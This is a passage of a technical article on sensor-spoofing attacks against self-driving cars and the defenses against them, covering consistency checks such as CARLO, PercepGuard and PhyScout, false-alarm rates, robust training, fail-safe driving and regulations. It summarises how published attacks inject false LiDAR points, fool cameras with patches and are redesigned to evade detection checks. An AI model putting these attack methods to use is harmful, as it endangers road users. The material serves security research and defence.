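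Waymo's mileage allows a rough estimate of how much the silence could hide. Stumpf gives a total of more than 270 million driverless miles, growing by 4 million a week. Suppose that there has been no publicly confirmed sensor attack in all that driving, and that a share $q$ of attacks would become publicly known. If attacks are equally likely on every mile, then with 95% confidence their rate $r$ is below

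$$r < \frac{3}{q \times 270 \text{ million miles}}$$

The 3 comes from the probability of seeing no events when the expected number is 3, which is about 5%.

| Share of attacks that become known | Highest rate consistent with no known attacks | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 90 million miles | One every 22 weeks |
| 10% | 1 per 9 million miles | One every 2 weeks |
| 1% | 1 per 0.9 million miles | Four a week |

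Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If almost every attack would come to light, the lack of reported attacks is good evidence that they are rare, but if only one in a hundred would, there could be several a week. The figures are upper limits, so the actual number could be zero in every row.

Aviation has much better figures on GPS interference. The UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. This is partly because outsiders can look for interference in the positions that aircraft broadcast. No such public record exists for cars, and a robotaxi company that noticed interference across its fleet could keep that private.

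## Detecting attacks by checking sensors against each other and against physics

A false reading that looks normal by itself may still conflict with another of the vehicle's measurements. For example, laser pulses may pass through a false car, or a "pedestrian" may be moving at 30 mph. Consistency checks look for these conflicts after the sensors take their readings. Unlike pulse fingerprinting or randomized chirps, they usually need no new sensor hardware. A single check can also detect different attacks that cause the same conflict. The main problems are false alarms and attackers who know how the check works.

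### Objects that laser pulses pass through

A LiDAR pulse normally stops at the first solid surface it hits. A car therefore casts a shadow in the point cloud, and a partly visible car must have something in front of it. The 2020 attack broke both rules by copying 60 points from a distant or half-hidden car to a position just ahead of the victim.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, which introduced that attack, also describes a defense called CARLO. For each vehicle the detector finds, CARLO takes all the points in that direction and calculates the share that lie behind the vehicle:

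$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

Suppose 1,000 pulses return from the direction of a car 6 meters away. A real car stops nearly all of them, so $g$ might be 5%. If the car consists of 60 false points, the other 940 pulses return from whatever is behind it, and $g$ is 94%.

This calculation takes about 5 milliseconds per vehicle, but points on the road surface can make the result unclear. Only in those cases does CARLO run a second test, which divides the space the vehicle supposedly fills into small cells and counts how many of them the pulses crossed without hitting anything. This test is more reliable but takes about 100 milliseconds. The average time is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

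On KITTI recordings, CARLO cut the attack's highest success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the vehicles it rejected were false, and the few real ones were at least 40 meters away. But the researchers had added false cars to every test scene. Attacks are rare on the road, so real cars would make up a much larger share of the rejections there, even if CARLO rejected real cars no more often than in the tests.

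The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about CARLO and tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the false points, leaving less empty space inside. This failed because the attacker could only move the points as a group, which hardly changed the size of the box. Attacks that inject more points are a more serious problem. The researchers estimated that about 1,500 false points could imitate a real car well enough that no check of this kind would detect the difference, and Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 into the scan of a Velodyne VLP-16. CARLO also does not protect against removal attacks, because it examines only vehicles the detector has found.

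### Objects that move unlike their label

A pattern on the back of a car can make a camera's detector label the car a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard on a highway. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a program that detects this attack by comparing an object's label with its movement. PercepGuard takes the box around the object in each frame and feeds the sequence of boxes to a small neural network, which predicts the label from the boxes' shape and movement alone. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

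PercepGuard needs about five frames. Its reported delay of 0.17 seconds assumes a camera that records 30 frames per second, but the five-frame minimum comes from recordings with five frames per second, in which five frames take about a second.

In tests on recorded drives, PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know could design the pattern to change the bounding box as well, for example by making it tall and narrow like a person's. The detection rate then fell to 86% for the largest patches, and to 42% when the attacker could alter most of the scene with a projector.

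Man and colleagues addressed this by adding speed data. A camera shows how an object moves relative to the car, so the object's actual speed also depends on the car's own:

$$v_{\text{object}} = v_{\text{car}} + v_{\text{relative}}$$

If an object labeled a pedestrian stays the same distance ahead of a car, it is moving at the car's speed. That is normal if the car is stopped, but a pedestrian can't keep up with a car traveling at 30 mph. Using speed data, PercepGuard detected 99% of the informed attacks in simulated drives.

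The team also tested PercepGuard on real vehicles, using a 40-inch screen on the vehicle in front or a projector in the one behind. It detected 43 of 45 attacks, missing two when both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Similar checks work on LiDAR data. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares this with where the detector finds them. It reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for false cars, at 41 scans per second, but leaves smaller objects to later work. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) uses a language model to check seven frames of data for contradictions, such as a stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign after three frames.

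#### Attacks designed to pass the check

*FlyTrap* (2025) tested motion checks against a more capable attacker who knows about the checks. The attack targets camera drones that follow a person. A pattern on the person's umbrella makes the tracking software shrink its tracking box, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies closer. The researchers then redesigned the pattern so that the boxes would also pass the motion check.

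The table shows how often two checks, PercepGuard and VOGUES, raised an alarm. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and checks whether the person's body moves naturally.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

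Redesigning the *FlyTrap* attack to evade the checks made it only slightly less effective, although *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) had reported that an informed attacker would need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often. Making it less sensitive so that it tolerated umbrellas would probably cause it to miss many of the attacks too.

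These results may not carry over to cars. The tests used drones that tracked one person, PercepGuard had no speed data, and the researchers had to rebuild part of VOGUES. Other defenses have done better in their inventors' own tests. For example, *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that its consistency check resists informed attackers.

Some attacks cause little conflict between sensors or with physics. The cardboard placed around a parked car slightly shifts the car's detected bounding box but leaves its label correct. Lou and colleagues found that PercepGuard detected this attack in only 4 of 400 scenes. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern that makes an object's estimated position shift smoothly as the viewing angle changes. The shift resembles real movement and caused unnecessary braking in one of the paper's case studies. According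 to the paper, consistency checks and sensor fusion should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Comparing one sensor with another

A false GPS position may fit the car's earlier positions but conflict with what the camera shows. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, look for this conflict using small, distinctive features in the image, such as the corners of windows. PhyScout locates these features in three dimensions from successive images. It then uses the car's reported movement to predict where they should appear in the next image, and measures the average error:

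$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \pi(TM_i) - k_i \rVert$$

Here $M_i$ is the position of a feature in space, $T$ adjusts it for the car's reported movement, and $\pi$ projects it into the image. The camera detects the feature at $k_i$. If a false GPS reading shifts the car's reported position 0.2 meters sideways and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a feature 10 meters ahead will be 20 pixels from its predicted place, and one 50 meters ahead will be 4 pixels off.

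PhyScout uses the same features to check obstacles. If the detector reports a car 10 meters ahead but the features inside the car's bounding box belong to a distant curb, the detection is probably false. If a car disappears from the detector's output but its features are still where they should be, the car is probably still there.

In a simulator, PhyScout detected all five types of conflict tested, in 55 to 75 milliseconds. Apollo, the driving software, took about 208 milliseconds to turn a false reading into a control command, so there was time to intervene. The researchers inserted the false data directly into Apollo's internal messages. In one test, they moved the car's reported position sideways by 0.2 meters in every frame. A slower drift, like the opening stage of FusionRipper, would be harder to detect because it would cause a smaller error in each frame.

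In the physical test, a small robot drove toward stop signs indoors at 1 meter per second, starting 5 meters away. PhyScout detected every altered sign and raised no false alarms, but these short runs involved far too little driving to estimate its false alarm rate on the road.

Xu and colleagues also considered attackers who know about PhyScout. In tests on recorded images from KITTI, changing its result required altering more than 62% of the features it used, and small, digitally added patches had almost no effect. But both experiments tested attacks meant to increase the error, which would cause a false alarm. The researchers did not test attacks that reduce the error, which an attacker would need to do to hide a false position. PhyScout also depends on the accuracy of the camera images it uses to check the other sensors.

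#### When the attacker falsifies several sensors

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard in simulation against an attacker who knew about it and could falsify both the camera images and the speed data it used. PercepGuard took the car's own speed from its speed sensor and other objects' relative speeds from LiDAR.

| Falsified sensors | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
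| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Falsifying the LiDAR data added little, because the changing size of an object's box already indicates its relative speed. Falsifying the speed sensor was more damaging, but the attacker would have to get within a few centimeters of it. The simulation also assumed that the attacker could synchronize all three attacks perfectly. The 72.7% figure therefore applies to an exceptionally capable attacker, but it covers only attacks that make a car look like a person.

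Among defenses from 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find tests in which the attacker falsifies all the sensors that the defense compares. The inertial check on LiDAR localization, for example, depends on the inertial sensors being accurate. PercepGuard and PhyScout do compare sensors, so the research gap is narrower than the one Khan and colleagues list, which is the absence of defenses that consider consistency between sensors.

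### Other vehicles as witnesses

A laser that creates a false car in one vehicle's scan will usually leave the scan of a vehicle across the street unchanged. In cooperative perception, vehicles send each other raw sensor data, extracted features or lists of detected objects by radio. The receiving vehicle converts the shared positions into its own coordinates and compares them with its own data. If one vehicle reports a car where another's laser pulses passed through empty space, at least one vehicle's data is wrong.

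Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe systems that compare satellite positions, camera images or LiDAR scans from several vehicles. These systems depend on good communication and on assumptions about which vehicles to trust.

Even without an attack, vehicles will disagree slightly about where objects are. If data arrives a tenth of a second late, a car traveling at 30 mph has moved 1.3 meters. If the sender's estimated heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 meters away appears 0.9 meters out of place. The check has to tolerate such differences, so an attacker could cause errors of a similar size without being detected.

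Sharing data also makes a new attack possible, in which a vehicle in the network reports a car that isn't there or leaves out a real pedestrian. This attack needs no laser or precise timing. Khan and colleagues include fabricated shared data among the threats that can make a vehicle miss obstacles. A digital signature can show which vehicle sent the data, but not whether the data is true. The receiver is better protected if it keeps its own detections separate, so that shared data cannot erase a pedestrian its sensors have detected.

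If three vehicles can see the same place, two honest ones can outvote an attacker. But shared data is most useful when something such as a truck blocks the receiver's own view, and often only one other vehicle can see behind it. The receiver then has nothing to check that vehicle's report against. Additional vehicles also help less against a physical object designed to fool a detector, since those with the same software may make the same mistake.

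### How often a check can be wrong

A check that runs on 10 frames per second examines 36,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 frames, the car will have one about every 2.8 hours.

A large fleet would have many false alarms at this rate. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 200,000 hours at an assumed average speed of 20 mph, so they would have about 72,000 false alarms a week. The earlier estimate of how many attacks could go unreported was at most about four a week, even if only 1% became known. With four attacks a week, there would be about 18,000 false alarms for every attack.

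Measured false alarm rates are also far above one in 100,000, although they are often per object instead of per frame. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects in recorded drives and 8% in simulated ones. At 5%, a car that tracks 200 objects in an hour would have 10 false alarms.

An obvious remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would be extremely rare. But whatever causes the first one, such as an umbrella, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Let $p$ be the chance that a false alarm begins in a given frame, and $c$ the chance that it continues into the next. The chance that a run of at least $k$ alarms begins in a given frame is then:

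$$P(k \text{ in a row}) = p\,c^{\,k-1}$$

The table uses one new false alarm per 100,000 frames and shows the average driving time between runs long enough to cause a reaction:

| Alarms required in a row | Distance covered while waiting at 30 mph | If alarms are independent | If half continue into the next frame | If 90% continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
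| 2 | 1.3 m | 32 years | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 5 | 5.4 m | Practically never | 44 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 10 | 12 m | Practically never | 1,400 hours | 7.2 hours |

When 90% of false alarms are followed by another, waiting for 10 in a row cuts false reactions by less than two thirds, and the car travels 12 meters before it responds. Requiring alarms from two different checks may work better if the checks make mistakes for different reasons. But an attacker then has to evade only one check to prevent a response, as with sensors that must agree.

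An attacker can also cause alarms deliberately. If the car brakes hard whenever it detects a conflict, creating an obvious conflict has the same effect as injecting a false obstacle.

### What robust training and certification can guarantee

Instead of detecting attacks, engineers can try to make the recognition model less sensitive to them. Adversarial training does this by including attacks in the training data:

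$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a sensor reading, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss of the model $f_\theta$. The program searches the set of allowed changes $\Delta$ for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The model learns to resist the kinds of change in $\Delta$ but may remain vulnerable to others.

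The results vary widely. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, training on attacked data stopped most of the attacks that hid cars. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* tried a simpler version, adding false cars to the training scans. This reduced the attack's success rate only from 84% to 70% on one detector and from 88% to 80% on another, and both detectors became over 10% worse at finding the real cars that were hardest to detect. Lou and colleagues reduced the success rate of their cardboard attack from 40% to 35%.

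Changing the detector itself worked better against false LiDAR points. The same 2020 paper added a network that examines the scan from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where the gaps between a false car's points are visible. This cut the attack's success rate to below 4.5% but made the detector slightly less accurate. Like CARLO, this design may fail if an attacker can inject enough points to fill the gaps.

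Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a different attack may still succeed. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Other certificates assume a limit on the size of a patch instead of the strength of the change. One method, derandomized smoothing, can classify an image many times, using a different narrow strip each time, and take a vote. Suppose there are 400 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide and starting one pixel apart. A patch 40 pixels wide can touch at most 59 of them. The patch could switch each of those strips' votes from the leading label to a rival, cutting the lead by two each time, so no patch of that width can overturn a lead of more than 118 votes.

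The guarantee holds only up to a certain sticker size in pixels, but a sticker of fixed physical size fills more pixels as the car approaches. A sticker that is 40 pixels wide from 20 meters away is 80 pixels wide from 10 meters, which is beyond the certified limit. Most of these proofs also cover only the label of a single image, while a car has to detect and track objects. *FlyTrap* notes that there appears to be no certified defense for software that tracks a single object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues mention that some systems that combine sensors have been certified.

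Falsified sensor readings are harder to certify against because the changes are rarely small. A false laser pulse can move a point by 15 meters, and a limit $\epsilon$ large enough to include that change would also include scans of different scenes. A certificate could instead limit the number of points changed, but an attacker who can replace all of the roughly 2,000 points from a car just ahead could make the scan match that of an empty road. No model given only this scan can tell whether the car is there.

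## Designing vehicles and safety rules for untrustworthy sensors

When a falsified scan looks exactly like a real one, the vehicle needs another sensor that the same attack does not affect. It also needs a safe way to drive while the two sensors' readings conflict, because it often cannot immediately determine which is wrong.

### Choosing sensors that fail separately

The number of sensors matters less than whether one cause can mislead several of them. Attacks described so far show several shared weaknesses:

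| What the attacker uses | Sensors it can affect |
|---|---|
| Near-infrared light | LiDAR, and cameras without an infrared filter |
| Film that bends light | Any camera or LiDAR it covers |
| Radio interference in the circuits | Cameras, LiDAR and inertial sensors |
| Sound or ultrasound | Inertial sensors, camera stabilizers and ultrasonic sensors |
| False satellite signals | GNSS receivers, and LiDAR scans that the car corrects using its GNSS position |
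| Specially designed objects | Cameras, LiDAR and radar |

A camera and a LiDAR measure different things, but both receive light, so a single strong infrared source could disturb both, though not radar. Adding a second LiDAR of the same model widens the view but adds little security. LiDARs that use different wavelengths are harder to attack together because an attacker's laser may barely affect one of them, as happened with the Ouster LiDAR in the comparison by Sato and colleagues.

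*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, lists a separate backup system and the use of different systems for the same task among possible safety measures, but does not require either.

### Lowering trust in a suspect sensor

Most alarms are false, so a vehicle that switched off a sensor at the first alarm would often lose good data. It can give the sensor less weight instead. In a Kalman filter, this means raising $R$, the assumed uncertainty of the suspect measurement. With the rejection test described earlier, the most that one false measurement can shift the estimate is:

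$$\text{largest shift} = \frac{P}{P+R}\sqrt{3.84\,(P+R)} = P\sqrt{\frac{3.84}{P+R}}$$

$P$ is the uncertainty of the filter's prediction. If $P$ is 0.01 m², raising $R$ from 0.01 to 0.09 m² cuts the largest shift from 0.14 to 0.06 meters. The improvement is limited because a higher $R$ also makes the filter accept larger errors. If the designer keeps the original rejection limit of 0.28 meters, the largest shift falls to 0.03 meters.

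An attacker can exploit the fact that lowering trust in one sensor gives the others more influence. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker had to wait until the car's LiDAR position became uncertain. An attacker might instead create that moment by disrupting the LiDAR conspicuously enough to make the car distrust it, then falsify the GPS. A safer design would let the overall uncertainty rise and would slow the car, without automatically relying more on GPS.

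If only a suspect sensor, such as a LiDAR, detects an obstacle, the vehicle still has reason to slow down. But if that sensor detects nothing, the vehicle should not take that as evidence of a clear road. The vehicle should also restore trust in the sensor gradually, so that an attacker can't regain influence each time by switching the interference on and off.

### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

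Slowing down is useful because it doesn't require knowing which sensor is wrong. A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance $D$ that its remaining sensors cover reliably:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

Here $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time before the brakes engage and $a$ is the deceleration. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 meters per second squared, the limits are:

| Distance covered reliably | Highest speed |
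|---|---|
| 80 m | 63 mph |
| 40 m | 43 mph |
| 20 m | 29 mph |
| 10 m | 19 mph |

The vehicle can also widen its gap to the car ahead. If its distance measurement could be off by 5 meters, it needs at least 5 extra meters.

If a driver needs 10 seconds to take control at 60 mph, the car travels 268 meters on doubtful data before the handover. Under the EU rules, a driverless vehicle with a driver's seat can switch to manual driving only when stationary. A remote operator can order it to stop but cannot drive it. An operator who relies on the vehicle's cameras may see the same false image as the software.

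As a last resort, the vehicle performs what the European Commission calls a minimal risk maneuver. It stops in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes about 4 seconds and 35 meters.

#### When the attacker wants the car to stop

A stopped car can block a tunnel or leave its passengers where a robber is waiting. The EU rules allow the vehicle to move again only after its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but an attacker who keeps interfering could hold the car in place. A single jammer might also stop many cars at once.

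If the remaining sensors are good enough, a better response is to use them to drive slowly to a safer place. A fleet operator can also compare incidents. If ten cars report the same trouble at one corner, interference is more likely than ten broken sensors, and the operator can send other cars by another route.

The EU rules partly address needless stops. Tests must confirm that a vehicle does not block lanes by making too many of these maneuvers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated valet parking, lets a car continue if a brief position error only made it seem to leave its permitted area. Much is still undecided internationally. A British paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists unanswered questions about when a vehicle should enter this stopped state and what should happen afterward.

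#### A needless stop against a missed obstacle

Suppose $C_s$ is the cost of stopping needlessly, $C_m$ is the cost of failing to stop for a real obstacle, and $p$ is the probability that the obstacle is real. Braking has the lower expected cost when:

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_m}$$

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability $p$ that a pedestrian is in its path exceeds 0.1%. A truck close behind makes hard braking more dangerous. If that lowers the ratio to 10, the threshold rises to 9%.

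Failing to detect a pedestrian is usually so much worse than braking unnecessarily that a car has to brake even for doubtful obstacles. Attackers can exploit this by injecting false ones. Braking gently reduces the problem because it does little harm if the obstacle is false and gives the other sensors time to check.

The EU's minimum tests check both that a vehicle avoids a pedestrian in its lane and that it doesn't brake harder than 5 meters per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. But these tests use real objects and involve no attacker.

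### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, leaving cameras to detect obstacles. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that LiDAR and radar make a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras, and the software then has to decide which is right. He also said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways that November.

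Waymo takes the opposite position. It presented its sixth-generation system in August 2024 with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, and emphasized their overlapping views and their ability to work at night and in bad weather. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, has promoted a design called True Redundancy, in which one set of software drives using only cameras and another drives using only radar and LiDAR. If each independently missed an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour once in 100 million hours.

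These arguments are mainly about ordinary safety, and they change when someone attacks the car. Mobileye's multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently, but an attacker tries to make both fail at the same time. Musk's question about which sensor to believe is also a security problem. A car without LiDAR cannot brake for false laser points, and FusionRipper and the frustum attack both exploited how software resolves conflicting data.

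Removing LiDAR removes the disagreement between it and the camera, but the camera may still be wrong. If a striped pattern makes an obstacle seem farther away, a camera-only car has no separate distance measurement to check against. Adding more cameras may not help if they all use the same recognition model.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, uses Tesla as its main example of the move to cameras alone. It argues that this move creates weaknesses throughout the system, while defenses for GPS, radar and LiDAR are relatively mature. The claim that those defenses are mature is doubtful, since researchers defeated pulse fingerprinting about a year after it looked effective. The claim about cameras is stronger, because every later stage of a camera-only system depends on the same images.

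The experiments described so far do not settle the dispute. Tu and colleagues compared LiDAR alone with LiDAR and a camera, but did not test a camera alone. The evidence favors using several kinds of sensor if each has its own detector and the vehicle does not dismiss an obstacle detected by one sensor because another missed it. There is much less evidence for simply adding LiDAR data to a single neural network.

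### Monitors on planning and control

A runtime monitor is a simple program that checks the driving software's decisions and can override them. One well-known rule for such a monitor comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017. It sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

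The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 mph, the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 22 meters. If the real gap is 10 meters but a false signal makes it look like 25, the monitor will approve it. A monitor therefore needs a source of data that the attacker has not corrupted, such as a radar that the planner does not use.

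Bouzidi and colleagues altered camera images to make end-to-end planners choose dangerous paths. A monitor using LiDAR might have rejected some of those paths, but one using the same altered images probably would not have.

A monitor can also compare the vehicle's response with its commands. If the steering angle and wheel speed imply a turn of 10 degrees per second but the gyroscope registers none, one of the readings may be false, or the tires may be slipping on ice.

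### What the rules require

The main security rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use. It covers type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model before sale. The table compares it with other rules, and with industry standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO):

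| Rule or standard | Sensor attacks included | Evidence from the manufacturer | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | GNSS spoofing and interference with sensors, but no specific camera, LiDAR or radar attack | Risk assessment, protective measures and test results | Manufacturer, then approval authority or its technical service, on a sample |
| ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity | Depends on the manufacturer's threat analysis | Threat analysis and a reasoned case for the vehicle's security | Manufacturer and suppliers |
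| ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault or attack | None, since it excludes cybersecurity threats | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Manufacturer and suppliers |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in vehicles | Its scope covers errors and hardware faults in AI components, not attacks as such | Safety argument for the AI components | Manufacturer and suppliers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | None of its own, since it relies on No. 155 | Safety analysis, validation results and an audited safety management system | Manufacturer, then approval authority or its technical service |
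| US cybersecurity guidance (2022) | Camera, LiDAR, radar and GPS attacks | None, since the guidance is voluntary | Manufacturer |

The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that No. 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434. So a manufacturer can use much of the same work for both.

#### Sensor attacks under Regulation No. 155

Manufacturers must consider every threat on the regulation's list and any other relevant risk, so they cannot ignore LiDAR spoofing just because the list omits it. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the sticker leaves the car's components untouched.

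The listed countermeasures fit sensor attacks poorly. To counter false GNSS messages, the vehicle must verify that messages are authentic, which ordinary civilian GPS signals do not allow. To counter interference with sensors, the manufacturer must secure systems that have remote access, but this does not stop someone from aiming a laser at a sensor from the roadside. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but the list suggests it under falsified driving data, such as mileage and speed. If a listed measure is not enough, the manufacturer must find another.

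The approval authority or its technical service tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented protections, focusing on risks that the assessment rated as high. An official test of sensor spoofing is therefore less likely if the manufacturer rates it as a low risk. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report at least once a year. It must also provide data for investigating attacks, which could help distinguish a false laser pulse from a software fault.

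#### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The 2022 rules require manufacturers to show that a vehicle's perception is robust against faulty sensor data and bad weather. Authorities must conduct or witness tests on a track and on the road, and cannot approve a vehicle based on simulation alone. They also test how the vehicle responds to a fault in any individual unit.

These fault tests are useful, but a broken sensor is usually easier to notice than a spoofed one. The approval report covers the vehicle's behavior after a single failure, so an attack on two sensors at once could go beyond what the authority has checked.

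The EU has limited most driverless models to 1,500 registrations a year. The 2026 amendment lifts this limit only for automated valet parking, at speeds up to 30 km/h. If the parking system relies on outside information, the manufacturer must ensure that the information is secure.

#### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). There are two versions. Countries can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, while under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognize one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it will be adopted six months after July 30, 2026, unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object.

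According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. An authority can therefore demand evidence about spoofing, but it has to know what to ask for.

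AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products, says in its summary *The UN GTR for ADS* that the new rules remain consistent with No. 155 on cybersecurity. They may therefore share its gaps. GlobalAutoRegs reported that in April 2026 the UN's cybersecurity group had a review of the new rules' security requirements on its agenda. Japan has also proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to trace why such a system made a decision.

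#### The United States and China

The most complete list of sensor attacks is in voluntary US guidance. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), from the road safety agency NHTSA, advises manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, camera blinding, and inputs that make machine learning systems detect things that are not there. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority tests them before sale.

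NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting public comments until July 2027. The possible chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include safety cases and testing methods, but none is specifically about cybersecurity.

China helped write the UN rules and is preparing a more detailed mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang [王], 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026 and included standardized test scenarios. Neither report mentions sensor spoofing.

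### What a sound test should include

None of these rules sets a standard test for sensor attacks. Earlier experiments suggest what one should contain:

- **The full driving stack.** The attacked software should drive the vehicle, and testers should count collisions, lane departures and needless stops, not just detection errors.
- **The production sensors and fusion software.** Testers should attack each sensor alone, then several together, and also try single objects designed to fool more than one.
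- **Realistic speed, light and weather.** Speed and daylight both affect how well attacks work, and rain or fog may weaken the sensor that the car relies on as a backup.
- **An attacker who knows the defense.** Testers need access to the defense and time to adapt their attacks to it, as the *FlyTrap* researchers did with PercepGuard.
- **Matching runs without an attack.** Otherwise, testers may credit the attack with misses that would have happened anyway, or approve a defense that constantly stops the car.

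Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defenses on how fast they are, how well they handle new threats, how easy they are to interpret and how much computing power they use. These scores would help a designer compare defenses, but speed and efficiency don't guarantee that a defense will prevent crashes.

Tests also need many runs to show that crashes are rare. If a car completes 20 independent attack runs without a crash, the true crash rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 crash-free runs. Simulation can supply many of them, if track tests first confirm that it reproduces the attack accurately.

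Soft dummies can replace cars and pedestrians in track tests, but they must produce realistic readings on every sensor. An inflatable car that reflects too little radar would make the radar seem less useful than it is. Testers should also repeat the attacks after major software updates, since a new recognition model may have different weaknesses.
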